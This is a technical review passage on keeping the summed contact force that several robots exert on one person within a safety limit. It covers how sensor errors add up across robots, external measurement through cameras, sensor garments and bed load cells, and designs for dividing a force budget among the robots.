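R describes which way the robot is facing. If the robot also reports torque, moving the reference point by an offset t adds t × f_room to it. An error in R turns the force without changing its size. For a 130 N push, a heading error of 5° creates a false sideways force of 11 N and misplaces a contact 1 m from the base by about 9 cm. Good calibration makes these effects minor. The median angular error between camera and arm in *ForceHarness* (2026) was 0.28°, which would create a false sideways force of 0.6 N for the same push. Heading errors do not affect S, so it is the safer measure for mobile robots, whose heading estimates may be wrong.

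The robots must also report forces with the same sign convention. Cao and Tang (2026), in *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, count a force as positive when the person pushes on the robot, while the equations of Song and colleagues imply the opposite. If a controller mixed the two conventions, it would calculate a resultant of zero for two robots that each push the person in the same direction with 130 N.

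The robots' clocks need to agree because contact forces change fast. If a robot advances at 5.2 cm/s into a chest that cannot move away and has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the force rises by 1,300 N per second, so a reading that is 20 ms old could be 26 N too low. In the SixthSense tests, Chen and colleagues synchronised the robot's clock with that of the laptop recording the reference force, and matched the readings by timestamp. Several robots would need the same arrangement, with timestamps that show when the sensor took the reading, not when the message arrived. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) lists imperfect synchronisation among the likely sources of error even within one robot.

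A cautious controller can replace each reported force with an upper estimate:

F_upper = F_reported + e + ra

Here e is the largest error expected from the sensor, r is the fastest rate at which the force could rise, and a is the age of the reading. At 1,300 N per second, a delay of half a second adds 650 N, several times the 140 N limit. An estimator as slow as SixthSense could therefore support a total-force limit only if the robots moved very slowly while in contact with the person.

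Next, the controller has to assign each contact to a person and a body part. *UniTac* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) located touches on a Franka arm to within 8.0 cm using joint sensors alone. That is precise enough to tell a shoulder from a knee, but it may not separate the chest from the abdomen, so the abdomen's lower limit should apply near the boundary between them. The controller also has to match the contact's position on the robot to the person's posture, which usually requires sensors independent of the robots. If two people are so close that either could have been touched, the controller should count the force towards both totals.

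Finally, it has to remove forces that do not act on the person. The force estimate in Cao and Tang's controller combines a person's push with unmodelled loads, tool changes and model errors, so a robot that picks up a 1.5 kg object appears to have about 15 N more contact force. The controller can subtract that weight if the robot measured it away from people. It can also discard a push against a table or another robot if it knows that the contact is there and that nobody is in between. An unexplained force should stay in the sum, because removing a contact with the person hides a real load, which is more serious than the needless stop caused by counting a table contact.

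### When the force takes another route

*The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) distinguishes direct contact from contact through an object. If a robot presses a tray against a patient, its wrist sensor measures the push together with the weight of the tray. If the tray also rests on a bed rail, the sensor can't show how much of the force reaches the patient. Attributing all of it to the patient is usually cautious, but it can underestimate the force if the tray acts as a lever. If the tray pivots on the rail and the robot pushes down three times as far from the rail as the patient's chest is, a 50 N push puts 150 N on the chest.

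Robots can also press on a person through a blanket, without touching them. If two robots stand on opposite sides of a bed and pull down on a blanket across someone's chest, each with tension T at an angle θ below the horizontal, the blanket presses on the chest with a force of 2T sin θ. When T is 100 N and θ is 30°, this force is 100 N. Both robots' contact points are beside the bed, so a controller that assigned forces purely by position would leave these forces out of the person's total.

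A more dangerous mistake can happen when two robots touch the same limb. If one robot pushes a forearm against the other with 100 N, they report equal and opposite forces, just as they would if they were pressing directly against each other. The only difference is the distance between the contact points, which is the thickness of the arm, and an 8 cm error in locating the contacts is enough to hide it. A rule that discards equal and opposite forces as contact between robots could therefore discard the forces squeezing a person's arm.

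A robot can also load a person without pushing. When a humanoid leans on someone, the person supports part of its weight, and if brakes or stiff gearboxes hold its joints, the motor current may be close to zero. A total calculated from motor current would then fall while the load stayed the same. This could happen just after a protective stop that applies the brakes and cuts the power. If the robot is still, the force through its feet can be compared with its weight. A 35 kg robot weighs 343 N, so if the floor supports 213 N through its feet, something else must be supporting the other 130 N. This check needs accurate force sensors in the feet or ankles, but Chen and colleagues note that precise ankle-force measurements are rare on real humanoids.

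### How wrong the total can be

If each of four robots may be wrong by up to 10 N, the summed force may be wrong by up to 40 N. If 10 N is instead a typical error, and the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel and the typical error of the sum is √4 × 10 = 20 N. Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly the errors move together. For n robots with the same typical error e and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the typical error of the sum is

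e√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With four robots and 10 N each, this gives 20 N when ρ is 0, 32 N when ρ is 0.5, and 40 N when ρ is 1.

The table applies the two extremes to the single-robot results. None of the totals comes from an experiment with four robots.

| Estimate | Typical error, one robot | Four robots, independent errors | Four robots, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with joint torque and base sensors, one contact (Han and Kim) | 2.6 N | 5.2 N | 10.5 N |
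| Standing humanoid (SixthSense) | 4.6 N | 9.2 N | 18.4 N |
| Arm with neither force nor torque sensors (Chen, Pan and Toker) | 7.5 N | 15 N | 30 N |

Even the last column understates the worst case, because it is based on typical errors. The largest error of the arm in the bottom row was 12.3 N, which would add up to 49 N across four such arms.

A safety limit should use the worst-case sum when the robots share a design, because their errors are then unlikely to be independent. *ForceHarness* reports that the force estimate of a Franka arm without a wrist sensor had only 0.03 to 0.05 N of noise at rest, but its zero point shifted by a few newtons with the direction of approach, joint friction and the angle of the wrist. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but not the shift. Four arms of the same model, reaching for the person in the same posture, could therefore all be wrong in the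 same direction.

A wrong constant in shared software would have a larger effect. *FACTR 2* notes that the scale of its estimates depends on the motor's torque constant, which usually comes from the manufacturer. If that value were 10% too low in all four robots, a true load of 520 N would appear as 468 N. The 52 N error would exceed the 40 N allowance, and comparing the robots with one another would not reveal it.

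With a 140 N cap on S and a possible error of 40 N, the system has to act when the reported sum reaches 100 N. If the scale may also be 10% low, it has to act at 86 N. Ten robots with 10 N errors would need a margin of 100 N, leaving 40 N for all of them together. The controller can recover some of that margin by counting only robots close enough to touch the person. It should not treat small readings as zero, because four robots each pressing just below a 10 N threshold would add almost 40 N that the sum did not include.

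## Measuring contact from outside the robots, with cameras and worn sensors

A measurement made on the person, or on whatever supports the person, can reveal errors that comparing the robots' reports would miss because all the robots share them, such as a torque constant that is 10% too low in all four arms. It does not depend on force data from the robots or their manufacturers. It may also detect contact from a robot that has no link to the controller, or a force that reaches the person through a blanket.

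Cameras, clothing with built-in sensors, and load sensors in a floor or bed could each supply such a measurement. A limited literature search found no study that used any of them to measure the combined force of several separate robots on a person. The accuracy figures below therefore come from other tasks.

### Force from motion and deformation

A camera does not record force, so software has to infer it from motion, from deformation or from visual cues learned from examples. Motion gives the resultant force by Newton's second law:

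R = m(a − g)

Here m is the person's mass, and the vectors a and g are the acceleration of their centre of mass and the acceleration due to gravity. For a 70 kg person, an error of 0.5 m/s² in the acceleration causes an error of 35 N in R.

The equation also does not determine how the force is divided among the contacts. *Movement science needs different pose tracking algorithms* (2019) explains that body motion is enough to estimate the force at a single contact, but that with several contacts many combinations of forces fit the same motion. Cameras can also be too slow. The forces in walking vary at up to about 20 Hz, but a camera taking 30 frames per second can follow variations only up to 15 Hz.

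Opposed pushes cancel in the net force R and leave the person still, so the squeeze force cannot be measured from motion. The same problem arises when a hand grips an object. According to *Ego2X* (2026), a single colour camera without touch sensors cannot uniquely determine the internal forces of a grasp in newtons. Extra cameras would measure motion better, but they still could not measure the squeeze, because it produces no motion.

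Cameras can be used to estimate contact force from how much a part deforms, if the part's stiffness is known. *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (2026) tracks the bending of a soft gripper of known construction. Its typical error was 0.23 N while the grip tightened and 0.48 N over the whole grasp. *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (2025) is more relevant here because it estimates how hard soft robot fingers press on a person's head. But its camera is mounted on the robot's wrist and also measures the bending of the robot itself.

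Estimating force from a dent in human tissue is much harder. At the 25 N/mm stiffness in DGUV's chest test, a 130 N press makes a dent 5.2 mm deep, so a 1 mm error in measuring the depth puts the force estimate off by 25 N. In Kroll and colleagues' stiffer model of the ribcage, the same error would put it off by about 50 N. Breathing also moves the chest wall by millimetres, and the robot's pad covers the dent. *SurgeMOD* (2024), which infers surgical forces from the movement of tissue in video, lists as a limitation that its estimates are not in absolute physical units.

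Watching the robots might be easier. If each one carried a soft pad of known stiffness with markings on its sides, an outside camera could estimate the force from how far the pad compressed. A pad that gave 1 mm for every 10 N would shrink by 13 mm under a 130 N press. The idea is untested, and manufacturers would have to agree on a pad, though they would not have to share force data.

### Force from learned cues

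Several systems from 2026 learn to estimate force from video paired with force measurements. In *EgoPHI*, Ilic, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) estimate the forces between hands and an object from a single head-worn camera image and a 3D model of the object. Measured hand-object forces are scarce, so they trained the system on simulated ones, calculated by placing virtual springs between the recorded shapes of hand and object. The mean error for the hands was 4.0 N on the dataset used for training and 5.2 N on a second dataset, both with simulated forces.

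In a test with real forces, eight people touched and gripped an acrylic cube and cylinder that measured finger pressure. The system's mean error was 0.5 N for the cube and 1.4 N for the cylinder. These figures overstate its accuracy because the contacts were light. Ilic and colleagues calibrated the objects only up to 9.8 N, and their simulation of the cylinder gave an average force of about 1 N. Only about 11% of the points that the system marked as touched were really in contact. It treats each image separately and estimates only the force at right angles to the surface.

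*EgoPhys* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the peak force when a person opens drawers and doors with a hand-held gripper. It used 336 short clips from a head-mounted camera, 36 of them for testing. The mean error was 5.2 N, or about 30% of the true peak. The system gives one value per clip, so it could not be used to limit force during the contact. When the parts of the model were tested separately, the one that encodes the scene and the objects did best, with an error of 5.8 N. Much of the estimate may therefore come from recognising what is being opened. That would help little with a robot arm, which can look the same whether it presses with 13 N or 130 N.

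*Vision-Language Models for Occupational Physical Exposure Assessment* (Rajabi, Ojelade and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to whole-body work. Thirty-five healthy adults lifted, carried, pushed and pulled a box weighing 6, 9 or 12 kg while up to three cameras filmed them and load cells measured the force at each hand. For people not in its training data, the model's typical error was 4.7 to 5.6 N in the two horizontal directions and 10.6 to 11.0 N vertically, or 21% to 32% of the static load on each hand.

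Rajabi and colleagues tested the model under favourable conditions. They gave it the mass of the box, which largely determines the vertical force, but no equivalent figure exists for a robot that presses on someone. They processed the video afterwards and did not test scenes with clutter or a blocked camera view. Errors grew with the weight of the box, and the heaviest box put only about 59 N on each hand. The model also tended to underestimate peak forces, so a safety system that relied on it could miss a force above the limit. Using several cameras reduced the shortfall in the vertical peak from nearly 5 N to about 2 N in two of the tasks.

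All three systems estimate forces that people or their tools apply, mostly at the hand. None estimates the force of a robot on a person's trunk, so their errors of a few newtons are little evidence of how accurately a camera could measure that force. A system for the trunk would need its own training data. *EgoTac* (2026) collected its data from participants who wore gloves with 264 force sensors and a head-mounted camera while they did more than 70 everyday tasks. Similar data for the trunk could come from filming volunteers in a sensor garment while robots pressed on them.

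### Hidden contacts and steady presses

Occlusion gets worse as more robots gather around a person. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that video of people touching a robot already suffers from occlusion and locates contacts imprecisely. Suppose each robot independently has a 30% chance of hiding a given contact from a given camera. With one robot and three cameras, at least one camera has a clear view of the contact 97% of the time. With four robots, the figure falls to 56% for any one contact and to about 10% for all four contacts at once. The 30% is an assumption, and real views are not independent, but a system that works with one robot could fail with four. The system should treat the force at a hidden contact as unknown rather than zero.

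A steady press is hard to measure with a camera, even with a clear view, because nothing moves after the first moment. *Improving the Plausibility of Pressure Distributions Synthesized from Depth Image* (2025) predicts the pressure under a motionless person in bed from a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. Gravity supplies the force in this case, so posture and body shape largely determine the pressure, but they do not reveal how hard a robot is pushing. Even in this easier case, according to the paper, earlier predictions with low error scores were often physically implausible.

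Cameras are more useful for locating the robots and the person's body parts than for measuring force. The controller can use these locations to assign each force the robots measure to a body part. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), a robot pulled a sleeve onto a volunteer's arm while a depth camera captured the shapes of the sleeve and arm, and the robot's own sensors measured the force.

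### Sensors in clothing

Sensors worn on the body measure the load where it arrives, whichever machine or object delivers it. They can also register both sides of a squeeze, including the side where the floor pushes back. Most use one of two effects. A capacitive sensor has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Textile-Based Flexible Capacitive Pressure Sensors*, give its capacitance as

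C_s = ε₀ε_r A / d

where A is the overlapping area of the layers, d the distance between them, ε₀ a physical constant and ε_r a property of the insulator. Pressure reduces d, so the capacitance rises. In a resistive sensor, pressure improves the contact between conducting materials, so the electrical resistance falls. Either way, software multiplies the pressure on each element by the element's area and adds the results to get the total force on the garment.

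That total is correct only if no element reaches the top of its range, and many soft sensors would. A 130 N press spread over 20 cm² produces 65 kPa. The resistive fabric in *Polypyrrole coated nonwoven fabric as a piezoresistive sensing material* responds up to 6.1 kPa. The bed mat in *Comparative evaluation of the sleep quality metrics* records up to 110 mmHg (14.7 kPa), and a capacitive array in *Loop closure grasping* (2025) measures up to 20.48 kPa. The table gives the most that each could register from that press, calculated from its range.

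| Sensor | Top of range | Largest force registered over 20 cm² | True force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive fabric (*Polypyrrole coated nonwoven fabric*) | 6.1 kPa | 12 N | 130 N |
| Bed mat (*Comparative evaluation of the sleep quality metrics*) | 14.7 kPa | 29 N | 130 N |
| Capacitive array (*Loop closure grasping*) | 20.48 kPa | 41 N | 130 N |

Some sensors have a higher range, such as the CushSense robot skin, whose range works out at about 61 kPa. A foam layer that spread the force over more of the garment would also help. But a designer has to check the sensor's range first, including the contact area used to calculate it. Zahir, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Twisted-Yarn Architecture on Pressure and Proximity Sensing Characteristics*, tested capacitive yarns at 0.4 to 3.9 MPa, but they calculated these pressures over a contact of about 0.07 mm² between two fibres, so the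 highest corresponds to a force of only about 0.3 N.

Large sensor arrays can be read fast enough to monitor slow pressing. In *Adaptive Compressive Tactile Subsampling*, Slepyan, Li and colleagues (2024) built resistive arrays with 1,024 elements. Reading every element gives about 55 frames per second. They reached about 1,000 frames per second by reading only about 55 elements per frame and reconstructing the rest from learned patterns. They tested whether this faster method recovered the shape of the contact and identified the object, but not whether it measured total force accurately, so a force limit should use the full scan until someone tests that. If one readout board scanned six such arrays in turn to cover more of the body, it would read each array in full about nine times per second.

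Slepyan and colleagues mounted two arrays on the chest of a mannequin, then punched the mannequin, hit it with a yardstick and shot it with foam bullets. They also had one person wear arrays on the arm, chest, leg, head, hand and foot. The contacts on that person included a tap on the arm, a caught ball and a footstep, but no press from a robot.

Kitamura, Murooka and colleagues (2026), in *TWINS*, covered more of the upper body at once, with 219 cells that measure both pressure and proximity. The chest has 63 cells, covering about 370 cm², and the rest are on the arms and grippers. The cells deliver ten readings a second. They sit on the hard outer shell of a device that a person wears to demonstrate movements to a robot, so they measure contact with the shell, not with the person's body.

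Small errors add up when software sums the readings of many sensor elements. *Development and Evaluation of a Data Glove-Based System for Assisting Puzzle Solving* notes that the elements of its textile glove can differ in zero point and sensitivity. If each of 1,024 elements read 0.05 N too high, the total would be about 51 N too high. The signal also changes with time and earlier loading. In the polypyrrole fabric, the output drifted by 1.64% in an hour and differed between loading and unloading by 8.68% of the full range.

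Bending can produce a false signal as well. The gloves in *Spark-0* (2026) have 460 sensing points each, and the software ignores 140 of them because they register pressure whenever the hand bends. A shirt would have the same problem at the elbows, armpits and waist, and ignoring those areas would leave gaps where a robot could press undetected.

Like CushSense, most of these sensors miss forces that act along the skin, which three-axis sensors can measure. *Quantitative Measurement of the Pressure and Shear Stress Acting on the Body* used a wearable sheet of three-axis sensors to study wheelchair seating, but only on dummies.

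### Tests against robots

The same literature search found no garment that researchers had tested on people while separate robots pressed on them. The closest test, in *Loop closure grasping*, used one very gentle soft robot and a 79 kg manikin. A sensor array covered 387 cm² of the manikin's lower back and took 20 readings a second while the robot grew between the back and the mattress.

Other studies have measured forces from robots that people wear, where the designer knows where the machine will press. Rubin, Schraeder and colleagues (2026), in *Force Sensing for Wearable Human-Robot Interfaces via Fluidic Innervation*, made a silicone pad with air channels whose pressure rises under load. They fitted it to a leg exoskeleton and recorded squats with the motors off. *A soft 3-DOF interaction force measurement system for estimating the biomechanical effects* describes adding three-axis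 sensors to the contact pads of a commercial wearable robot, which increased its weight by 0.49 kg. Neither approach covers unplanned contact elsewhere on the body, such as a passing robot touching a shoulder blade.

Before any trial on people, a team could test the garment on a bench. They could put it on one of the body-imitating instruments described in *A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications*, have several robots press on it, and compare the total force the garment measures with the total the instrument measures.

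### Washing, fit and refusal

Whether a garment is practical may depend on how well it withstands washing. The polypyrrole fabric still worked after seven washes, but its fibres had begun to split, and the paper describes it as suitable for disposable or limited use. *Review of Breathable Electronics* describes a capacitive textile that survived more than ten washes and stayed stable at up to 70% relative humidity. Someone who needs clean clothes every day would reach ten washes in less than two weeks. According to the British Safety Council's *Get smart how textile technology can protect workers*, smart workwear is more likely to succeed if people can wash it like ordinary workwear.

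Moisture is also a problem between washes. *Thin fabric pressure sensors and TinyML smart gloves for edge IoT* found that sensitivity fell slightly as humidity rose from 40% to 65%, and did not test wetter conditions. Sweat or a spilled drink could make the fabric much wetter. Water has a much higher ε_r than air or fabric, so a soaked capacitive sensor could register a press when nothing is pressing on it.

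A sensor garment's readings change with how it fits. *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* lists fabric tension, body shape, slippage, and taking the garment off and putting it back on as influences on the signal. The system would need to re-zero the sensors after each dressing, while nothing is pressing on the person. That is difficult for someone who is dressed in bed, because the mattress presses on their back.

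During sleep, the mattress presses on the garment for hours, and the software has to distinguish that pressure from a robot's. A sensor or cable that is harmless during the day may also become a pressure point. The person wears no garment in the bath, where a robot that helps with washing is in constant contact with them. Rajabi and colleagues point out that wearable sensors can also be uncomfortable and need calibration and charging. Some people will refuse to wear the garment, and a person with dementia may take it off without telling anyone. The system must not treat a missing garment as zero force. A cautious rule would let only one robot at a time touch a person whose garment is absent, wet or uncharged.

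### Floors and beds

Sensors under the person avoid these problems, because nobody has to wear anything. Shafi, Farooq and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Development of Smart Weight Measurement, Lateral Turning and Transfer Bedding*, describe hospital bedding that weighs the patient with load cells. If the robots stand beside the bed, the same cells would measure

reading = weight + downward pushes − upward pushes

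If four robots each pressed down on a 70 kg person with 130 N, the reading would rise from 687 N to 1,207 N. The change gives the robots' net downward force without any data from them. The next table compares this force with the squeeze force C, taken along the line of the pushes.

| What the robots do | Change in the bed's reading | C |
|---|---|---|
| Four press down on the chest with 130 N each | +520 N | 520 N |
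| Two press on opposite sides of the chest with 130 N each | 0 | 130 N |
| One presses down on the chest with 130 N, another lifts the legs with 130 N | 0 | 130 N |
| One leans on the mattress beside the person with 130 N | +130 N | 0 |

In the second and third cases, the load cells do not detect the squeeze. Cells that also measure horizontal force would not detect the second either, because the two pushes cancel before they reach the bed. The last case would cause a false alarm. In a full lift, the bed's reading falls to zero and the load cells provide no information about the forces on the person.

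An instrumented floor can also miss a contact when the robot stands on the same platform as the person. If the robot presses down on the person with 130 N, the load under the person rises by 130 N and the load under the robot falls by the same amount, so the platform's total does not change. The floor therefore needs many small sections, and software that tracks who or what is standing on each. A force plate under one person avoids this problem. *Providing physical relief for nurses by collaborative robotics* used one to measure ground forces in a study of the strain on carers turning a patient simulator, with and without a robot's help.

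Pressure mats also map where the load falls, so they can distinguish a press on the chest from one on the thigh. The mat in the sleep-quality study has 1,600 sensors in a 1.8 m by 0.7 m area, and repeated measurements of a dummy varied by 2.7%. A mat cannot show what is happening on top of the person, or the position of a limb that is off the bed. Clever, Kapusta and colleagues (2018) found in *3D Human Pose Estimation on a Configurable Bed from a Pressure Image* that raised limbs make the posture ambiguous. *BodyMAP* (2024) combines a mat with a depth camera to estimate both the posture of a person under a blanket and the pressure on their body.

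Experience outside the laboratory is limited. *Technical Characteristics and Biomedical Applications of Flexible Pressure Sensor Matrices* reviewed 16 studies of beds with built-in pressure sensing, and only five took place in real-life settings such as nursing homes and operating theatres.

### Comparing the methods

| | Cameras | Worn sensors | Floor and bed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 4 to 11 N for hand forces; unknown for robots pressing on the trunk | Unknown for total force on a person; limited by range, drift and fit | Good for net downward force; none for a sideways squeeze |
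| Delay | At least 33 ms per frame at 30 frames per second, plus processing | 18 ms per full scan of 1,024 elements; 100 ms in TWINS | Short for load cells, but the person's own movements disturb the reading |
| Coverage | Everyone in view, except hidden contacts | Only the wearer, and only where there are sensors | Only someone on the bed or floor section |
| Privacy | Poor: records the body, the room and visitors | Moderate: can reveal breathing and movement | Better: load cells reveal weight and presence, mats also posture |
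| Readiness for safety-rated use | Low for force, because the estimate depends on a learned model | Low until tests cover wear, washing and poor fit | Highest for net load, because the physics is simple and the cells can be duplicated |

The last row is a judgement based on how the methods work, not on a survey of certified products. A safety rating for detecting a person would not cover estimating how hard something is pressing on them.

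For a person in bed, load cells are the best starting point, with cameras to locate the robots. Only a garment could also measure the sideways squeeze, and it would first have to pass the bench test. Privacy need not rule out cameras, since a home system could process the images locally, as Rajabi and colleagues did on their university's own computers, and then delete them immediately.

### Stopping when the sources disagree

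An outside sensor can be useful even if it is too crude to enforce the limit alone, because it can show that the robots' reports are wrong. The two sources have to be compared on the same quantity. A bed measures net downward force, so the controller should work out from the robots' reports what the bed ought to read, and stop the robots if

|B − P| > e_B + e_P

for longer than a set time. B is the measured change in the bed's reading, P the change predicted from the reports, and e_B and e_P are the largest errors expected in each.

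Allowing 10 N for the bed and 10 N for each of four robots gives a threshold of 50 N. A robot that reports no contact while pressing down with 130 N would cause a difference well above this. The faulty torque constant would barely exceed the threshold at a true load of 520 N, where the error is 52 N, and would go undetected at a true total of 140 N, where the error is only 14 N. The check therefore detects large failures but does not replace calibration. An installer could find the smaller fault by having each robot press on the empty bed in turn and comparing its reported force with the load cell readings.

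Where the robots and the outside sensors measure the same load, the controller should apply the total-force limit to the higher figure at once, without waiting for this comparison. The timer for disagreement only allows for differences in delay, and a few tenths of a second may be enough. If the robots' total is higher, an outside sensor may have reached the top of its range, or a robot may be pushing on the mattress. If the outside total is higher, a robot may be reporting too little force, or a visitor may have sat down on the bed. Stopping is reasonable in both cases, provided it does not leave the robots pressing on the person.

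Some checks do not require measuring force. If a camera or worn sensor shows that a robot is touching the person while that robot reports no contact, the controller has enough reason to stop the robot.

Agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than disagreement. If two robots squeeze a person from opposite sides and both report zero, the bed's reading does not change either, so the two sources agree on the wrong load. They can also agree because they share an error. If developers train a camera system on force readings from the robots it is supposed to check, it will learn the faulty torque constant.

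## Dividing one limit among several robots

After estimating the total force on a person, a system must divide the limit on that force into a separate limit for each robot. For example, the limit for the chest is 140 N, applied here to the sum of the force magnitudes because that sum can be calculated without knowing the forces' directions. If two robots can reach the person and each robot's reading may be wrong by 10 N, the readings may together be 20 N too low, which leaves a force budget of 120 N. Robot A requests 90 N to steady the person, and robot B requests 60 N to hold a dressing in place. Either request alone would be acceptable, but together they exceed the budget by 30 N.

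The builder could give every robot a fixed share of the limit, let a shared safety controller assign shares as needs change, or have the robots agree on shares by exchanging messages. There is no known published system to draw on, so the comparison below is based on calculation. It assumes that no robot is compromised.

### Fixed shares

If n robots can reach the person and each has a 10 N error, an equal fixed share is

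share = (140 − 10n) / n

This gives 60 N each for two robots, 25 N each for four and 0 N for fourteen. The installer needs to know only the maximum number of robots that could touch the person at once and the largest possible error in their readings. The robots don't need a network, and the installer can test each one alone.

The drawback is that some of the allowed force can go unused. With two robots, B gets its full 60 N and A gets 60 N of the 90 N it requested. With four robots in reach and two of them idle, A and B get 25 N each, while the other 50 N of the budget is reserved for the idle robots. Useful work can fall by more than the force does. If the dressing needs 40 N to stop a bleed, pressing with 25 N may achieve nothing.

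Fixed shares fail when the installer's count of robots is wrong. If a fifth robot arrives with its own 25 N share, the five robots can report a total of 125 N while pressing with a total of up to 175 N.

Robots can do some useful things with even less than a 25 N share. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid with force thresholds between 5 and 15 N, which a user can adjust while the robot is running. They chose this range partly for comfort. Over a typical hugging contact area of about 16 cm², the pressure would be 3 to 9 kPa, and they cite a study in which children's soft hugs stayed below 7 kPa. With the threshold set to 10 N, the force needed to move the robot's wrist stayed around 10 N in different postures, while two comparison controllers resisted with peaks of 25 N and 51 N.

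Each of these thresholds applies to a single link, so a robot can stay within them and still exceed a 25 N share. The controller treats both shoulders, elbows and hands as possible contacts. If all six pressed on a person with 10 N each, the robot would apply 60 N in total, or 30 N at the lowest setting. Lu and colleagues also report that real forces sometimes exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 N, which could add as much as 18 N across six contacts.

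In training, the vector sum of the simulated forces on the robot's links was limited to 30 N about the torso. This limit was meant to keep the overall disturbance to the robot within bounds, but the opposed forces of two arms in a hug would largely cancel in the sum. Each robot's share of the limit on the person therefore has to cover the whole robot, which must then divide it among its own contacts. If six contacts split 25 N equally, each would get about 4 N, less than any threshold used in training.

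### A shared safety controller that assigns shares

A shared safety controller can start from what the robots request and change it as little as possible. If rᵢ is the request of robot i, uᵢ its share and B the budget, the controller chooses the shares that

minimise Σ(uᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to Σuᵢ ≤ B and uᵢ ≥ 0

Squaring the differences penalizes one large cut more than several small ones, so the best solution cuts every request by the same amount until a share reaches zero. The two requests exceed the budget by 30 N, so each loses 15 N, leaving A with 75 N and B with 45 N.

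The total is still 120 N, the same as with fixed shares. The controller has only spread the shortfall, so A loses 15 N instead of 30 N and B loses 15 N instead of nothing. Its main advantage comes when some robots are idle. With four robots in reach and only A and B requesting force, the budget is 100 N and each request is cut by 25 N. A then gets 65 N and B gets 35 N, twice the total they would get from fixed shares. If the controller can establish that the two idle robots are too far away to touch the person, it can drop the allowance for their errors and return to 75 N and 45 N. But if all four robots try to press with 130 N, as in the example at the start, each gets 25 N under either design.

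However, an idle robot with a share of zero has no allowance for an accidental touch, whereas under the fixed shares it had 25 N. The controller has to keep such a robot away from the person or hold part of the total force limit in reserve.

Equal cuts also reduce light contacts by a larger fraction than firm ones. Suppose a third robot requests 10 N to hold a sensor against the skin. The equal-cut rule then gives the three robots 65 N, 35 N and 0 N, so the sensor comes off. Scaling all three requests by the same factor would give about 56 N, 38 N and 6 N. A designer can also multiply each squared difference by a weight. In the two-robot example, making A's weight twice B's changes the shares to 80 N and 40 N.

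None of these rules checks whether a task still works after its share of the force limit is cut. A robot that supports part of someone's weight needs a minimum share as well as a maximum, and the dressing may need one too. If the minimums add up to more than the total limit, no division is acceptable, and the controller should either refuse one of the tasks before contact begins or schedule them one after the other.

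To do all this, the controller needs each robot's request, its latest force reading with the time of measurement, and enough information about positions to tell which robots could touch the same person. It does not need to control the robots' movements. *Quadratic Programming for Multirobot and Task-Space Force Control* (Bouyarmane, Chappellet and colleagues, 2019) combines the models of several robots, and of whatever they touch, in a single optimisation that calculates the motion and the interaction forces together. A limit on the force on a person could in principle be added as a constraint, but the optimisation would need a model of every robot and of the person. A controller that only divides the limit handles just a few numbers per robot, so engineers could keep it much smaller, which would make a safety-rated version easier to build and assess.

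The controller is also a single point of failure. If it stops while A holds a 75 N share, A might keep that share indefinitely, and B might restart with its fixed share of 60 N. The forces they report could then total 135 N, while the actual total could be as high as 155 N.

### Shares that the robots agree among themselves

Robots can reach the same division without a central device. In one common method, they all cut their requests by the same amount, compare the new total with the budget and adjust the cut. If each robot increases its cut every round by a quarter of the remaining excess, the total for A and B goes from 150 N to 135 N, then to 127.5 N and 123.8 N. The excess halves each round and is below 1 N after five rounds.

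Every intermediate total exceeds the budget, so the robots must finish the exchange and round the shares down before they change their force limits. If each round of the exchange takes 20 ms, five rounds take 100 ms, and every change in a request restarts the process.

Researchers have used methods of this kind for robots that handle objects together. In *DisCo* (Shorinwa, Devlin and colleagues, 2024), each robot plans its own contact forces and exchanges messages with its neighbours until the plans are consistent. In simulated tasks, the method was 2.5 to 5 times as fast as a centralised planner and succeeded about three times as often. That advantage comes from splitting up a hard planning problem, whereas dividing 120 N among a few robots is simple arithmetic. The method also produces a plan for moving objects and does not set a limit that holds at every moment of contact with a person.

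Robots can avoid rounds of negotiation by transferring part of one robot's force limit to another. If robots A and B each start with a limit of 60 N, B can lower its limit to 45 N and then send a message telling A to raise its limit by 15 N. If the message is lost, the total drops to 105 N, which is safe but leaves 15 N unused. If the message is duplicated, A would add 15 N twice and reach 90 N, making the total 135 N instead of 120 N. Numbering the messages prevents this by letting A recognize and ignore duplicates.

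A broken network is the most dangerous failure. If A and B lose contact and each treats the other as gone, each may use the full single-robot budget of 130 N. With the errors included, the total force on the person could reach 280 N, twice the limit. If a robot stops communicating, its share must therefore stay reserved.

This rule conflicts with methods in which robots communicate only when something changes. Zhuang, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, used such a method to coordinate two Franka arms and substantially reduced how often they communicated. With a shared force budget, however, silence could mean either that nothing has changed or that the link has failed, so the robots would need to signal regularly that they are still connected, even when their forces are steady.

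The table compares the three designs for requests of 90 N and 60 N.

| | Fixed share | Shared safety controller | Agreement among robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | The largest number of robots in reach, and their errors | Every robot's request, force and position | Which robots are taking part, and their requests |
| Two robots in reach | 60 N + 60 N | 75 N + 45 N | 75 N + 45 N, once settled |
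| Four in reach, two idle | 25 N + 25 N | 65 N + 35 N | 65 N + 35 N, once settled |
| Most serious failure | More robots than planned | Controller or link fails while shares are unequal | Network splits and each part uses the whole budget |

For a small group of robots around one person, the shared controller seems the better way to assign extra force, with fixed shares as a fallback. Having the robots agree among themselves makes more sense where no one can install a central device.

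### Shares that expire

The fallback works only if the controller lowers one robot's share before raising the other's. To move from 60 N each to 75 N for A and 45 N for B, the controller first lowers B's share. It raises A's share only after B has backed off and confirmed that its measured force is no more than 45 N. If the controller raised A's share first, the measured total could briefly reach 135 N and the actual total 155 N.

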